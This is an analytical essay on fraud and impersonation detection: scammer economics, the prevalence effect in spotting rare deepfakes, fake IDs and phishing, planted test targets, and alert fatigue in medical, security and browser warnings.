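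Herley warned that security experts who lack data on actual harm tend to argue from the worst case, which makes almost any advice look worthwhile. A weighted average avoids that mistake only if people assign the weights honestly. If they exaggerate every danger, they end up with more checks than anyone can carry out.

### The attacker's false positives

Herley's 2009 calculation also treats the number of attacks as fixed, when in reality criminals respond to what pays. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, looks at the problem from their side. A scammer who spends weeks corresponding with someone who never pays has made a false positive. If C is the cost of pursuing one person, G the net gain from a victim and d the share of people who would pay if pursued, then pursuing everyone is profitable only when

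d > C / (G + C)

When that condition fails, the scammer has to be selective. The best threshold is a likelihood ratio of [(1 − d) / d] × [C / G], which has the same form as the defender's rule.

In one of Herley's examples, a victim is worth nine times the cost of a failed attempt. Shown one person who would pay and one who wouldn't, the scammer can tell which is which 90% of the time. If 1 person in 10 would pay, the scammer profits most by pursuing 82% of those who would pay and 18% of those who wouldn't. If only 1 in 100 would pay, those shares drop to 34% and 1.3%. A tenfold drop in the number of people who would pay therefore reduces the number of actual victims 24-fold.

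Herley explains the absurd emails about Nigerian fortunes this way. Sending them costs almost nothing, but answering the replies takes work. An implausible story drives away sceptics who would waste the scammer's time, leaving only the most gullible. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Perhaps unsuccessful beginners send most of the Nigerian emails, while a few better-written ones make more of the money. The objection weakens his explanation of the emails, but not the general point that scammers have to be selective when conversations take work.

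AI that can hold a conversation lowers that cost. If C fell a hundredfold in Herley's example with 1 potential victim in 100, the most profitable strategy would be to pursue 98% of the potential victims and 62% of everyone else. The scammer would pursue nearly 40 times as many people and find almost three times as many victims. He would have little reason to keep the story implausible, because a sceptic who drops out after ten messages would cost him almost nothing. Cheaper conversation also weakens a defence Herley suggested, planting decoys to waste scammers' time. But criminals still need people and accounts to move the money, and AI may not make those much cheaper.

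In the same model, fraud can return when checks lapse. Suppose 5% of the people a scammer approaches would pay if nobody checked, and each payment brings in 99 times the cost of an approach. The scam is profitable as long as more than 1% pay, so checks have to stop at least 80% of the payments to prevent a profit. If people relax because fraud has become rare, the scam becomes profitable again and the base rate rises. One person who stops checking hardly affects this and can rely on everyone else's checks to keep scammers away, but a bank that drops a check for all its customers may bring scammers back. If AI cuts the cost of an approach tenfold, the scam is profitable when only about 0.1% pay, and checks would have to stop 98% of the payments.

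## Do people miss more fakes when fakes are rare?

Fraud can return if people relax once it becomes rare, and people do relax when they search for other rare things, such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. Both volunteers and professionals miss a larger share of these when they appear less often, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. The few experiments on deepfakes, false identity documents and fraudulent emails are less consistent, and one found that people missed a smaller share of fakes when fakes were rarer.

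### Rare targets in visual search

In 2005 the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Other researchers have since found this tendency to miss more targets when they are rare with letters on a screen, road hazards and mammograms, and among trained radiologists and airport security officers.

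When targets are rare, people might miss more of them because they stop searching sooner or because they demand more evidence before calling something a target. Only the second reason is likely to matter much for a phone call, where there is just one voice to judge.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared people's performance when 1% to 30% of the images contained a target with performance when 40% to 60% did. When targets were rare, people used a much stricter criterion for reporting one (an effect size of 1.8, where researchers usually call 0.8 large). Their sensitivity, or ability to tell whether a target was present, showed no reliable change, so they made fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits. The true shift in criterion may be smaller than 1.8, because small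 studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

The prevalence effect is easy to confuse with the *vigilance decrement*, in which people detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was studying wartime radar operators, had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. The jumps were brief, so a moment's inattention could make people miss one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, however, that in a screening task the image stays in view until the observer moves on.

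The two effects also call for different responses. Rest can restore a tired watcher, but it doesn't make targets more common. Call-centre staff who listen for fraud all day could suffer from both effects. A parent who receives one call from a cloned voice in ten years isn't keeping watch, so only the prevalence effect could apply.

### Deepfakes, false IDs and phishing emails

Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*, tested the effect on deepfake video. Participants watched silent 12-second clips of a single face, 100 clips each in most conditions. They judged each clip real or fake, then learned whether they were right. The researchers had removed the most obvious fakes, along with any they couldn't tell from the original. Half the clips were fake in one condition and a fifth in another. Three more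 conditions kept the half-and-half mix but made viewing harder.

The paper reports 180 people per condition. Its overall total of 913 and its statistical tests imply that about 90 in each condition saw ordinary deepfakes and the rest saw an altered version described below.

| Condition | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the clips fake | 73% | 28% | 1.29 |
| A fifth of the clips fake | 55% | 16% | 1.19 |
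| Clips cut to two seconds | 65% | 28% | 1.04 |
| Counting digits while watching | 67% | 31% | 1.03 |
| Degraded picture | 66% | 40% | about 0.65 |

(The last figure follows from the two rates beside it, since the paper prints 4.57, which doesn't fit them.)

Rarity reduced the hit rate more than any of the other three conditions, from 73.3% to 54.8%. Sensitivity fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. The criterion, which Josephs and colleagues measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves, rose from about zero to 0.48. The other conditions mainly made fakes harder to see.

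This shift was not simply carelessness. When a fifth of the clips are fake, an observer with a d′ of 1.19 who wants to make as few errors as possible should set the criterion at

ln(0.8 / 0.2) / 1.19 ≈ 1.16

This observer would catch only about 28% of the fakes. The participants raised their criterion less than half as far. They were right about 78% of the time, up from 73% when half the clips were fake, though they could have scored 80% by calling every clip real. Raising the criterion is a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as when someone could lose their savings, but the participants did not face that risk.

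Checking identity documents is closer to detecting impersonation, because the observer has to decide whether someone is who they claim to be. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) reports three experiments with 78, 704 and 1,462 people. Each participant compared 100 faces with photographs on IDs, and 10%, 50% or 90% of the pairs showed two different people. Participants accepted more impostors when impostors were rare, and so did the professionals among them, who included police officers, border officers, security guards and bouncers. In the first two experiments, participants were also worse at telling matching pairs from mismatched ones when either kind was rare, so needing more evidence before calling a pair a mismatch may not fully explain the errors.

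Weatherford and colleagues suggest a reason experience might even make the problem worse. People often look different from a photograph that is several years old, and a screener who rarely meets an impostor learns to attribute the difference to age, glasses or a new haircut. Listeners can similarly blame an odd-sounding voice on a bad line or a cold.

The evidence on email is mixed. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave participants a simulated clerical job handling 300 emails that contained sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails and were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. But at 1%, each participant received only three attacks, so one mistake changed a person's miss rate by 33 percentage points.

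Wei's (2023) master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate the finding with real emails, and more of them, at phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. Misses, sensitivity and criterion did not differ significantly between the groups. An experiment with so few attacks per person can easily miss a real difference, so this one null result doesn't refute the effect. But the email finding needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

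Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which, as a filter removes more attacks, people become more likely to fall for those that remain. On Wolfe's figures, people would miss 35 targets among 1,000 images if half the images contained a target, but only three if 1% did. The number of targets falls by 98% and the number of misses by 91%. A company that assumes its staff will stay as alert as before will therefore overestimate the filter's benefit, but the filter is still worth having.

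### When rarity makes people more suspicious

*Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants and real and fabricated speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Only the third experiment, with 1,006 people, varied the proportion of fabricated speeches. Each participant judged 20 speeches, of which either 4 or 16 were fabricated. The researchers did not tell participants the proportion, and revealed which speeches were fake only at the end.

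The group that saw many fakes was 7.2 percentage points more accurate on real speeches than the group that saw few, and 5.8 points less accurate on fabricated ones. People were less inclined to call a speech fake when fakes were common, which is the reverse of the prevalence effect. Groh and colleagues suggest that people don't expect a very high share of fakes and so hold back from calling most of what they see fake. The differences were small, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The lower rate was still 20%, so the experiment provides little evidence about fakes that are really rare.

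Psychologists have seen this reverse pattern elsewhere. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues showed volunteers a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some purple dots blue. The same thing happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. People widened each category as its examples became scarce, which Levari's group named *prevalence-induced concept change*. Someone who did this with fakes would catch more of them but also accuse more genuine callers.

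### Why feedback matters

Feedback can at least partly explain the difference between the two patterns. Levari's volunteers received none. Caruso and colleagues describe a follow-up by Lyu and others in which people widened the category when they had no feedback and narrowed it when they learned after each answer whether they were right. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports a similar result for pictures of skin lesions. Rarity made people more cautious about calling a lesion cancerous when they had feedback, but without it there was only a weak hint of the reverse. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025) examined the same question using blood samples. According to Caruso and colleagues, rarity made both novices and experts stricter when they had feedback, and neither group shifted significantly without it.

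Tests of identity also suggest that feedback matters. Megan Papesh and colleagues found a prevalence effect in matching unfamiliar faces only when participants had feedback. In *You shall not pass* (2020), an earlier study of fake IDs by Weatherford's group, feedback magnified the shift in criterion. Josephs and colleagues gave feedback after every clip, whereas Groh and colleagues gave none until the end, which could explain why the two groups found opposite effects. But their experiments also differed in other ways. Groh's participants judged two very familiar politicians, often with sound, while Josephs's judged silent clips of strangers.

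The likely reason is that people learn the base rate from feedback. When fakes are rare, nearly all the feedback people get confirms that "genuine" was the right answer, so they give it more readily. Without feedback, someone who has found few fakes may wonder if they are overlooking some and start to accept weaker evidence that something is fake. In visual search, the effect occurs without feedback but is larger with it.

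If this is right, feedback should reduce misses when fakes are common. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, had 110 people judge two sets of 40 videos, half of them fake, and told them the answer after each one. When they judged the same videos again, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on one set and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the other. They missed fewer fakes without raising more false alarms. But they may have remembered some answers, so the result doesn't show that they would do better on new videos.

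People learn quickly that a genuine call was genuine, but a fraud victim may find out weeks later or not at all. A daughter who really did call mentions it at dinner, and a manager may complain within minutes if an employee doubts a real request. This pattern seems more likely to produce the prevalence effect than Levari's widening, because people constantly learn that they were right to trust and rarely learn that they missed a fake. The experiments gave feedback on both kinds of error or on neither, so nobody has directly tested the effect of this uneven feedback.

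People may also learn the wrong kind of lesson from late feedback. Caruso and colleagues cite research in which a delay disrupted the learning people do without noticing, but left deliberate learning intact. They suggest that the prevalence effect comes from the unnoticed kind. A victim who discovers a fraud after a month might then resolve to be more careful but still judge the next call much as before.

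People who never receive feedback also differ from Levari's volunteers, who had to classify every dot. Someone answering the phone has usually not asked themselves whether the caller is real. In Groh and colleagues' fifth experiment, 200 people were each given ten speeches, on average half of them fabricated, and wrote down whatever came to mind. Their comments expressed suspicion about 32.4% of fabricated videos with sound and 6% of real ones, compared with 13.0% and 8.6% for sound alone. So people expressed no suspicion about roughly seven in eight fabricated audio recordings, even though fakes were common, because nobody had asked them whether the speeches were real.

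### How far the laboratory is from real life

The experiments on fakes used rates between 1% and 90%. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, even the 1% condition has 100 times as many fakes as real life, and the 20% condition used by Josephs and Groh has 2,000 times as many. Most of the rare-target conditions in Caruso and colleagues' analysis of visual search also had much higher rates, between 2% and 5%. Breast screening in North America is closer, with three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

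The best evidence on much rarer targets comes from Airport Scanner, a mobile phone game in which players look for prohibited items in luggage. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed millions of its trials in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2013) and found a logarithmic relationship between how often an item appeared and how often players found it. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science.

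Even 0.15% is 15 times the assumed rate for fakes. That rarity also applied to particular types of item, not to prohibited items as a whole. Players may have missed an unusual item partly because they had hardly ever seen one and didn't know what it looked like. Someone hearing a cloned voice for the first time could have the same difficulty, but this is different from being reluctant to say "fake".

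Estimates of the miss rate at very low prevalence are not very reliable if they come from extending a straight logarithmic line, because they depend heavily on the starting figures. Wolfe's figures imply about 14 more misses per 100 targets for each tenfold fall in prevalence, which would bring the miss rate to about 57% at 1 in 10,000. With the figures from Josephs and colleagues, the hit rate would reach zero before fakes became as rare as 1 in 100.

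A direct experiment would have to be very large. To measure the hit rate to within five percentage points, researchers would need judgements of nearly 400 fakes. If 1 item in 10,000 were fake, they would have to collect almost four million judgements in total. A participant who spent ten seconds on each item would see one fake about every 28 hours. For the foreseeable future, claims about how people perform at realistic rates will rest on extrapolation or on records from real organisations.

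The theory predicts many misses when fakes are rare. Even the ideal observer in the previous section missed 87% of fakes when they made up 1 in 10,000 cases.

### Planting known fakes

If people miss targets because targets are rare, an organisation can add test targets. Airports in many countries do this with *threat image projection*, software that inserts images of guns or bombs into X-rays of real passengers' bags. A screener who spots one learns at once that it was a test. Managers use the results to monitor screeners and send those who do badly for more training. Companies do much the same when they send their own staff simulated phishing emails.

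*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether planting extra targets helps people find rare ones. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. A tenth of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. The experiment added 50 displays that all contained one, each followed by feedback, which raised the share with a target to a quarter. With these added, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms did not increase. Gains in later experiments were moderate. The hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in the third and from 68.7% to 74.4% in the fourth.

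The benefit was seriously limited in the second experiment, where participants looked for two letters, T and O. The more often a letter appeared among the planted targets, the more its detection improved, but when all the planted targets were one letter, detection of the other didn't improve at all. Eye-tracking in the third experiment suggested that this was because planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes without making them search more of the display. Feedback helped somewhat but wasn't essential, so most of the benefit seems to have come from making targets appear more common.

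A company that plants fake emails therefore can't assume its staff will notice a cloned voice. Practice on last year's clones might not help with this year's either, if the flaws that give them away have changed. Becker and colleagues leave open the possibility that planting a variety of weapons would help people detect weapons in general, and the same might be true of fakes. Their explanation also depends on people choosing where to look, and there is no obvious equivalent to that choice when someone listens to one voice.

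There is little field evidence. Becker and colleagues cite research that found airports using threat image projection detected more threats than those without it, and that screeners found the work more engaging, but the performance data are secret. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

Planting test fakes would also be awkward in ordinary life. To raise the share of fakes from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, someone would have to plant about 100 fakes for every real attack. A person who receives 20 calls and messages a day would then get a planted fake every five days. A finance department might accept that for payment requests, but few parents would accept regular test calls in a clone of their child's voice.

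### Bursts of practice and a different question

A less demanding variant concentrates the practice in short bursts. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including slower responses and pairs of searchers, and only these bursts improved the detection of rare targets. Targets were common and people got feedback during the bursts, which were separated by long stretches with rare targets and no feedback. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* adds that the bursts increased false alarms. When Becker and colleagues inserted 50 trials of this kind, half of them with a target, detection improved without more false alarms, perhaps because their task was so easy that false alarms were rare throughout.

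By analogy, a payments team could start the day with ten recorded requests, half of them fake. But Weatherford and colleagues report that such bursts have failed in studies of face matching, as have extra time and warnings about errors. Face matching is more like detecting impersonation than searching for letters is, so those failures are more relevant here.

Other researchers have changed the feedback itself. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment on mammograms in which exaggerated reports of misses made people so ready to see cancer that the usual effect reversed. An employer could also exaggerate misses, but staff would then raise more false alarms and would probably stop believing the reports once they found out.

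Becker and colleagues describe a remedy that removed the prevalence effect completely. Participants picked the item that most resembled a target, instead of deciding whether a target was present. They often picked the target when there was one, but they also picked an item on every display without one. When other researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back.

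That drawback matters less where each check takes little effort and the number of checks is fixed. A finance team could call back the oddest request each day, whether or not anyone believes it is fake. The team would need to rank the requests but would not need a criterion for how suspicious a request must be, so the rarity of fakes could not raise it. Nobody appears to have tested this against impersonation. It would also work only if the team called every day, because deciding whether a request was worth a call would bring the criterion back.

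### Pooling judgements

Josephs and colleagues also took the majority verdict on each video. It was correct 84% of the time when half the clips were fake and 82% when a fifth were. Individuals averaged 72.9% when half were fake, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence* (2023). The researchers conclude that groups withstand poor viewing conditions better than individuals do.

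That conclusion may be too optimistic for rare fakes. The 82% combines real and fake videos, so it doesn't show how many fakes the majority caught. Pooling judgments cancels out individual errors but not a reluctance that everyone shares. Suppose 15 people judge a fake independently and each has a 55% chance of catching it. A majority will catch it about 65% of the time. If rarity lowers each person's chance to 30%, a majority will catch it only 5% of the time, much less often than any one member would. A group facing rare fakes should therefore act even when only a minority of its members are suspicious. With a false alarm rate of 16% per person, a majority would almost never flag a genuine video, so the group would have some room to lower its threshold.

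Pooling judgments suits a public video that thousands of people can watch before it does much harm, but a phone call usually has only one listener. Even in visual search, some experiments found that adding a second person reduced the prevalence effect, while others found no benefit.

### Making the fakes look fake

The most effective intervention in Josephs and colleagues' study raised sensitivity. They used a program that predicts which parts of a fake face contain flaws a person might notice, then exaggerates the movement there so the face ripples and warps. People who saw these altered fakes caught 95.1% of them when half the clips were fake and 94.9% when a fifth were. False alarm rates were 3% and 2%, and d′ was about 3.8 both times. With the two bell curves so far apart, people can become somewhat stricter about calling a clip fake and still catch nearly every fake.

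But the researchers altered every fake in the experiment and left every real clip alone. In use, the program would first have to work out which videos are fake, which is the hardest part of the job, and its hit rate would limit viewers' hit rate. If it found half the fakes, and people judged the rest as they judged ordinary deepfakes at 20% prevalence, they would catch about 75% overall. They might do worse, because Josephs and colleagues warn that people who get used to rippling faces may pay less attention to the subtler flaws in fakes the program has missed.

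Viewers must also believe the signal. In a second study, 298 people first rated each video without help. They then saw either a written verdict or the altered video, and could change their rating. The verdicts were always correct. Rippling faces persuaded people more often than written verdicts did, yet people who saw them still identified only 64.4% of the fakes. This study used a different selection of fakes, without the easiest and hardest ones. Participants also got no feedback this time, so they couldn't learn that a rippling face always meant a fake.

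With a real detector, a rippling face wouldn't always mean the video was fake. If 1 video in 10,000 were fake, the detector that raised about 111 false alarms for every true one would distort about 111 genuine videos for every fake. Viewers who got feedback would soon learn that a video with a rippling face is nearly always genuine.

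## Why do repeated alerts lose their effect?

*Alert fatigue* is the usual name for a decline in attention and response among people who receive many alerts, most of them false or unimportant. It has at least three causes. People who learn that rippling faces are nearly always genuine have a good reason to stop believing alerts about them. People also stop noticing alerts they have seen many times, and they skip alerts they have no time for. A remedy for one of these causes may not affect the others.

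*Habituation* is a weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. The *cry-wolf effect* is learned distrust of an alarm that is usually false. *Overload* occurs when alerts arrive faster than people can deal with them, so people leave some unhandled even if they notice and believe every one.

| Cause | The response weakens when | The response should recover when |
|---|---|---|
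| Habituation | the same alert keeps appearing, even if it is always right | people have a break from it, or it looks different |
| Cry-wolf effect | more of the alarms are false | the alarms become more accurate, or people can check them |
| Overload | more alerts arrive per hour or per decision | fewer alerts arrive, or people have more time |

Experimenters can separate distrust from habituation by changing one thing at a time. If two groups receive the same number of alarms but one group's are more often false, a difference in response points to distrust. If only the look of the alarm differs, a difference in response points to habituation. Records from hospitals and companies rarely let researchers separate the two, because systems that raise many alerts usually repeat the same ones and are usually wrong.

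### Getting used to a warning

People begin to habituate to computer warnings almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and dropped further after that.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured how attention to warnings changed over a working week. On five consecutive days, 15 people lay in a brain scanner and rated the severity of 160 security warnings, mixed with 100 pictures of ordinary software, while a camera tracked their eyes. Their eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. Distrust is an unlikely explanation for the decline, because the warnings were only pictures and could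 not turn out to be false alarms.

A second experiment measured behaviour. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three phone apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as permission to sell their browsing data. The students saw about five warnings a day, and a little over a third of them listed a dangerous permission.

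Among students whose warnings always looked the same, the share of dangerous apps they rejected fell from 87% to 55%. Among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance, sometimes with an animation, it fell only from 87% to 76%. Both groups saw the same kinds of permission and came to no harm when they ignored a warning, so distrust should have affected them about equally. If it did, habituation to a fixed appearance explains roughly 21 of the 32 percentage points the first group lost. The other 11 could reflect distrust, boredom with the task, or habituation to the changing warnings.

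### Learning that an alarm is usually false

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which is called *probability matching*. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none. Repetition alone can't explain why the response rate followed the share of true alarms. In a dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) found that the alarm's urgency and the main task's difficulty also changed response rates, but only modestly.

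Probability matching, or answering alarms only as often as they are true, is a poor strategy if people can't tell which alarms are true. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true, and ignoring a true one does ten times as much harm as answering a false one. If answering a false alarm does one unit of harm, answering all 100 alarms does 75 units and ignoring them all does 250. Someone who matches answers a random quarter of the alarms, so they answer about 19 false ones and miss about 19 true ones. This does about 206 units of harm, nearly as much as ignoring every alarm.

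The problem would be worse for a fraud detector like the one described earlier, where only one alarm in 112 is real. Staff who responded to alarms at that rate would answer about 90 of the 10,089, and on average fewer than one of those 90 would be a real fraud. This assumes that people would behave as the students did even at rates far below those in the experiment, though, and they might instead ignore every alarm.

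People ignore fewer alarms from an unreliable system when they can check whether each alarm is true. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 participants, who worked on several tasks at once while an alarm system helped with one of them. The share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants couldn't check the alarms and at most half were true, most participants left a significant number unanswered. This cry-wolf effect was much smaller when they could look at the underlying data, even though looking took time away from another task. The benefit remained when each check took more work. Adding another task did change how people responded, which suggests that overload can undo some of this benefit.

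False alarms can also make correct warnings less useful. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes two experiments in which people watched road scenes for hazards. A warning sound that was right 80% of the time helped them find hazards about 0.4 seconds sooner when its only errors were in timing. When its errors included false alarms, the sound didn't help, however reliable it was overall. Hazards were more common in one experiment than in the other, which may explain part of the difference.

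### Too many alerts to read

Hospitals have the longest records of ignored alerts. Prescribing software interrupts doctors with an alert when a drug might interact with another or trigger an allergic reaction, and doctors can override it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was life-threatening.

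Overriding an alert can be the right decision. The most common reason clinicians gave was that they had noted the problem and would take precautions, and the most common recorded reaction was itching. Override rates show that alerts seldom change decisions, but not whether clinicians failed to read the alert, disbelieved it, or considered it and disagreed.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records covered about 1.27 million reminders (to give a vaccine, for instance) and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

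Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. At that rate, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, so the number of alerts during a visit seems to matter more than how busy the clinician is overall.

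Ancker and colleagues count repeats as a form of overload, but repeats fit the cry-wolf effect at least as well, since a second reminder about the same patient rarely contains anything new. Repeats could also be a result of clinicians ignoring reminders, rather than the cause, because the software may show an ignored reminder again at the next visit.

Ancker and colleagues' test of habituation was weaker. They tracked six newly introduced reminders, and only one, for flu vaccines, showed an early peak followed by a fall. Acceptance of that reminder probably fell because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But the typical clinician was already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year, and may have stopped paying attention to reminders in general long before these six were introduced. They also cite a study of a different alert, which asked doctors to refer patients to a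 clinical trial, where the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Accurate messages can overload people too. In a randomised trial that Ancker and colleagues describe, health workers received public health messages by email, fax or text. Each additional message per week cut the odds of recalling a message's content by 41%. If half the recipients would otherwise have remembered it, one more message a week would reduce that share to about 37%. An agency that issues frequent, accurate fraud bulletins may face the same problem.

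Overload is most extreme in security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's network for intruders. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million alerts over four years from one such centre at a supercomputing facility, or about 79,000 a day. At ten seconds each, reading them all would take about 219 hours of work every day, so nobody could investigate every alert individually. Slides by Yang (2024) list 227 reports of real attacks at the same facility between 2002 and 2022, or about 11 a year. The two figures can't be used to calculate the share of alerts that came from real attacks, because they cover different periods and one attack can set off many alerts.

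In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied analysts' opinions of the problem. The study was qualitative, so the 99% in the title is better read as an impression than as a measured rate. The researchers argue that alarms that analysts can interpret would reduce burnout and allow quicker reactions.

### Alerts that people still heed

Repeated alerts don't necessarily lead people to ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how users of two web browsers responded to 25.4 million security warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

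| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The site's certificate has a problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The first two kinds of warning came from Google's list of dangerous sites and were nearly always correct. Certificate warnings, the kind Herley had complained about in 2009, often resulted from a harmless mistake by the site's owner. People therefore heeded the first two kinds much more than certificate warnings.

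Accuracy is only part of the explanation, because Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users. Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a site's faulty certificate, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one such site and visits another nine times. That person clicks through one of two warnings in Firefox and nine of ten in Chrome, although the behaviour is the same. Chrome also refused to let users past certificate errors on some important sites, so its figures left out many of the warnings that people were most likely to heed. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this refusal could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers' click-through rates.

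Users also showed signs of fatigue within Chrome. The most common certificate error made up 56% of certificate warnings, and users clicked through it 82% of the time, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. They clicked through the less common warnings for expired certificates 57% of the time and took about a second longer.

Air traffic controllers also receive many false alerts, and they seem to cope well. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that two aircraft were about to come too close together. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. Yet controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to the true ones and no more likely to leave them unanswered. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off.

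But those alerts were right slightly more than half the time. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment in which people answered promptly when 39% or more of the alarms were true and slowed down only at 25%, so the controllers' good record is weak evidence of how people treat alarms that are right one time in a hundred. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examines a much worse system in West African airspace. Of its 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, 313 were false, mostly because the software displayed one aircraft as two. In a survey of 26 controllers, 73% said they still analysed each alert before acknowledging it, while 27% said they simply suppressed them. People may overstate their diligence in a survey, and with only about one alert a day, analysing each one took little effort.

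Some medical alerts have kept their effect for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted it 60% to 66% of the time each year from 2020 to 2024. They accepted only 40% of the alerts for patients who had already had such a painkiller, but about 96% of the rest, calculated from the paper's figures. When a patient has already taken the drug safely, the doctor has a reason to doubt the alert.

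The alerts that worked were mostly right, or went to people who could quickly check them against more reliable information, such as a controller with a radar display or a doctor with the patient's medication history. The phishing warning and the genetic alert also contained information the recipient probably didn't have, and left people an easy way to stay safe, such as closing the page or choosing another painkiller.

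### Which remedies work?

Changing how a warning looks can reduce habituation, but it doesn't reduce false alarms. It worked for three weeks in the app experiment, but by then people were still rejecting fewer dangerous apps than at the start, and nobody knows how long the novelty would have lasted. A clearer design can also help. After Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to steer people towards the safe choice, the share who heeded it in ordinary use rose from 37% to 62%. But if a warning is usually false, making it more persuasive will mostly lead people to abandon genuine calls and payments.

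Designers sometimes make a warning harder to dismiss, but Akhawe and Felt found little sign that this helps. Firefox users needed three clicks to get past a certificate warning, and 84% of those who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as many times as they have to.

Removing low-value alerts addresses both distrust and overload. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after irrelevant drug alerts were removed. The rate can fall this way even if pharmacists are no more attentive than before. If they override 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removes 500 that they always overrode, they will override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%. They will still have 500 fewer interruptions. A better test of attention would be whether they accept more of the remaining alerts than they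 did before.

Graded alarms sort alerts by how likely or how serious the threat is. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital system with three levels. It stopped 96.9% of the doubtful prescriptions that set off a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those that set off a warning and 1% of those that set off a reminder. The levels covered different kinds of error, so the labels alone don't explain the gap. But the 52,146 reminders stopped only 517 prescriptions, which probably didn't justify the attention they took.

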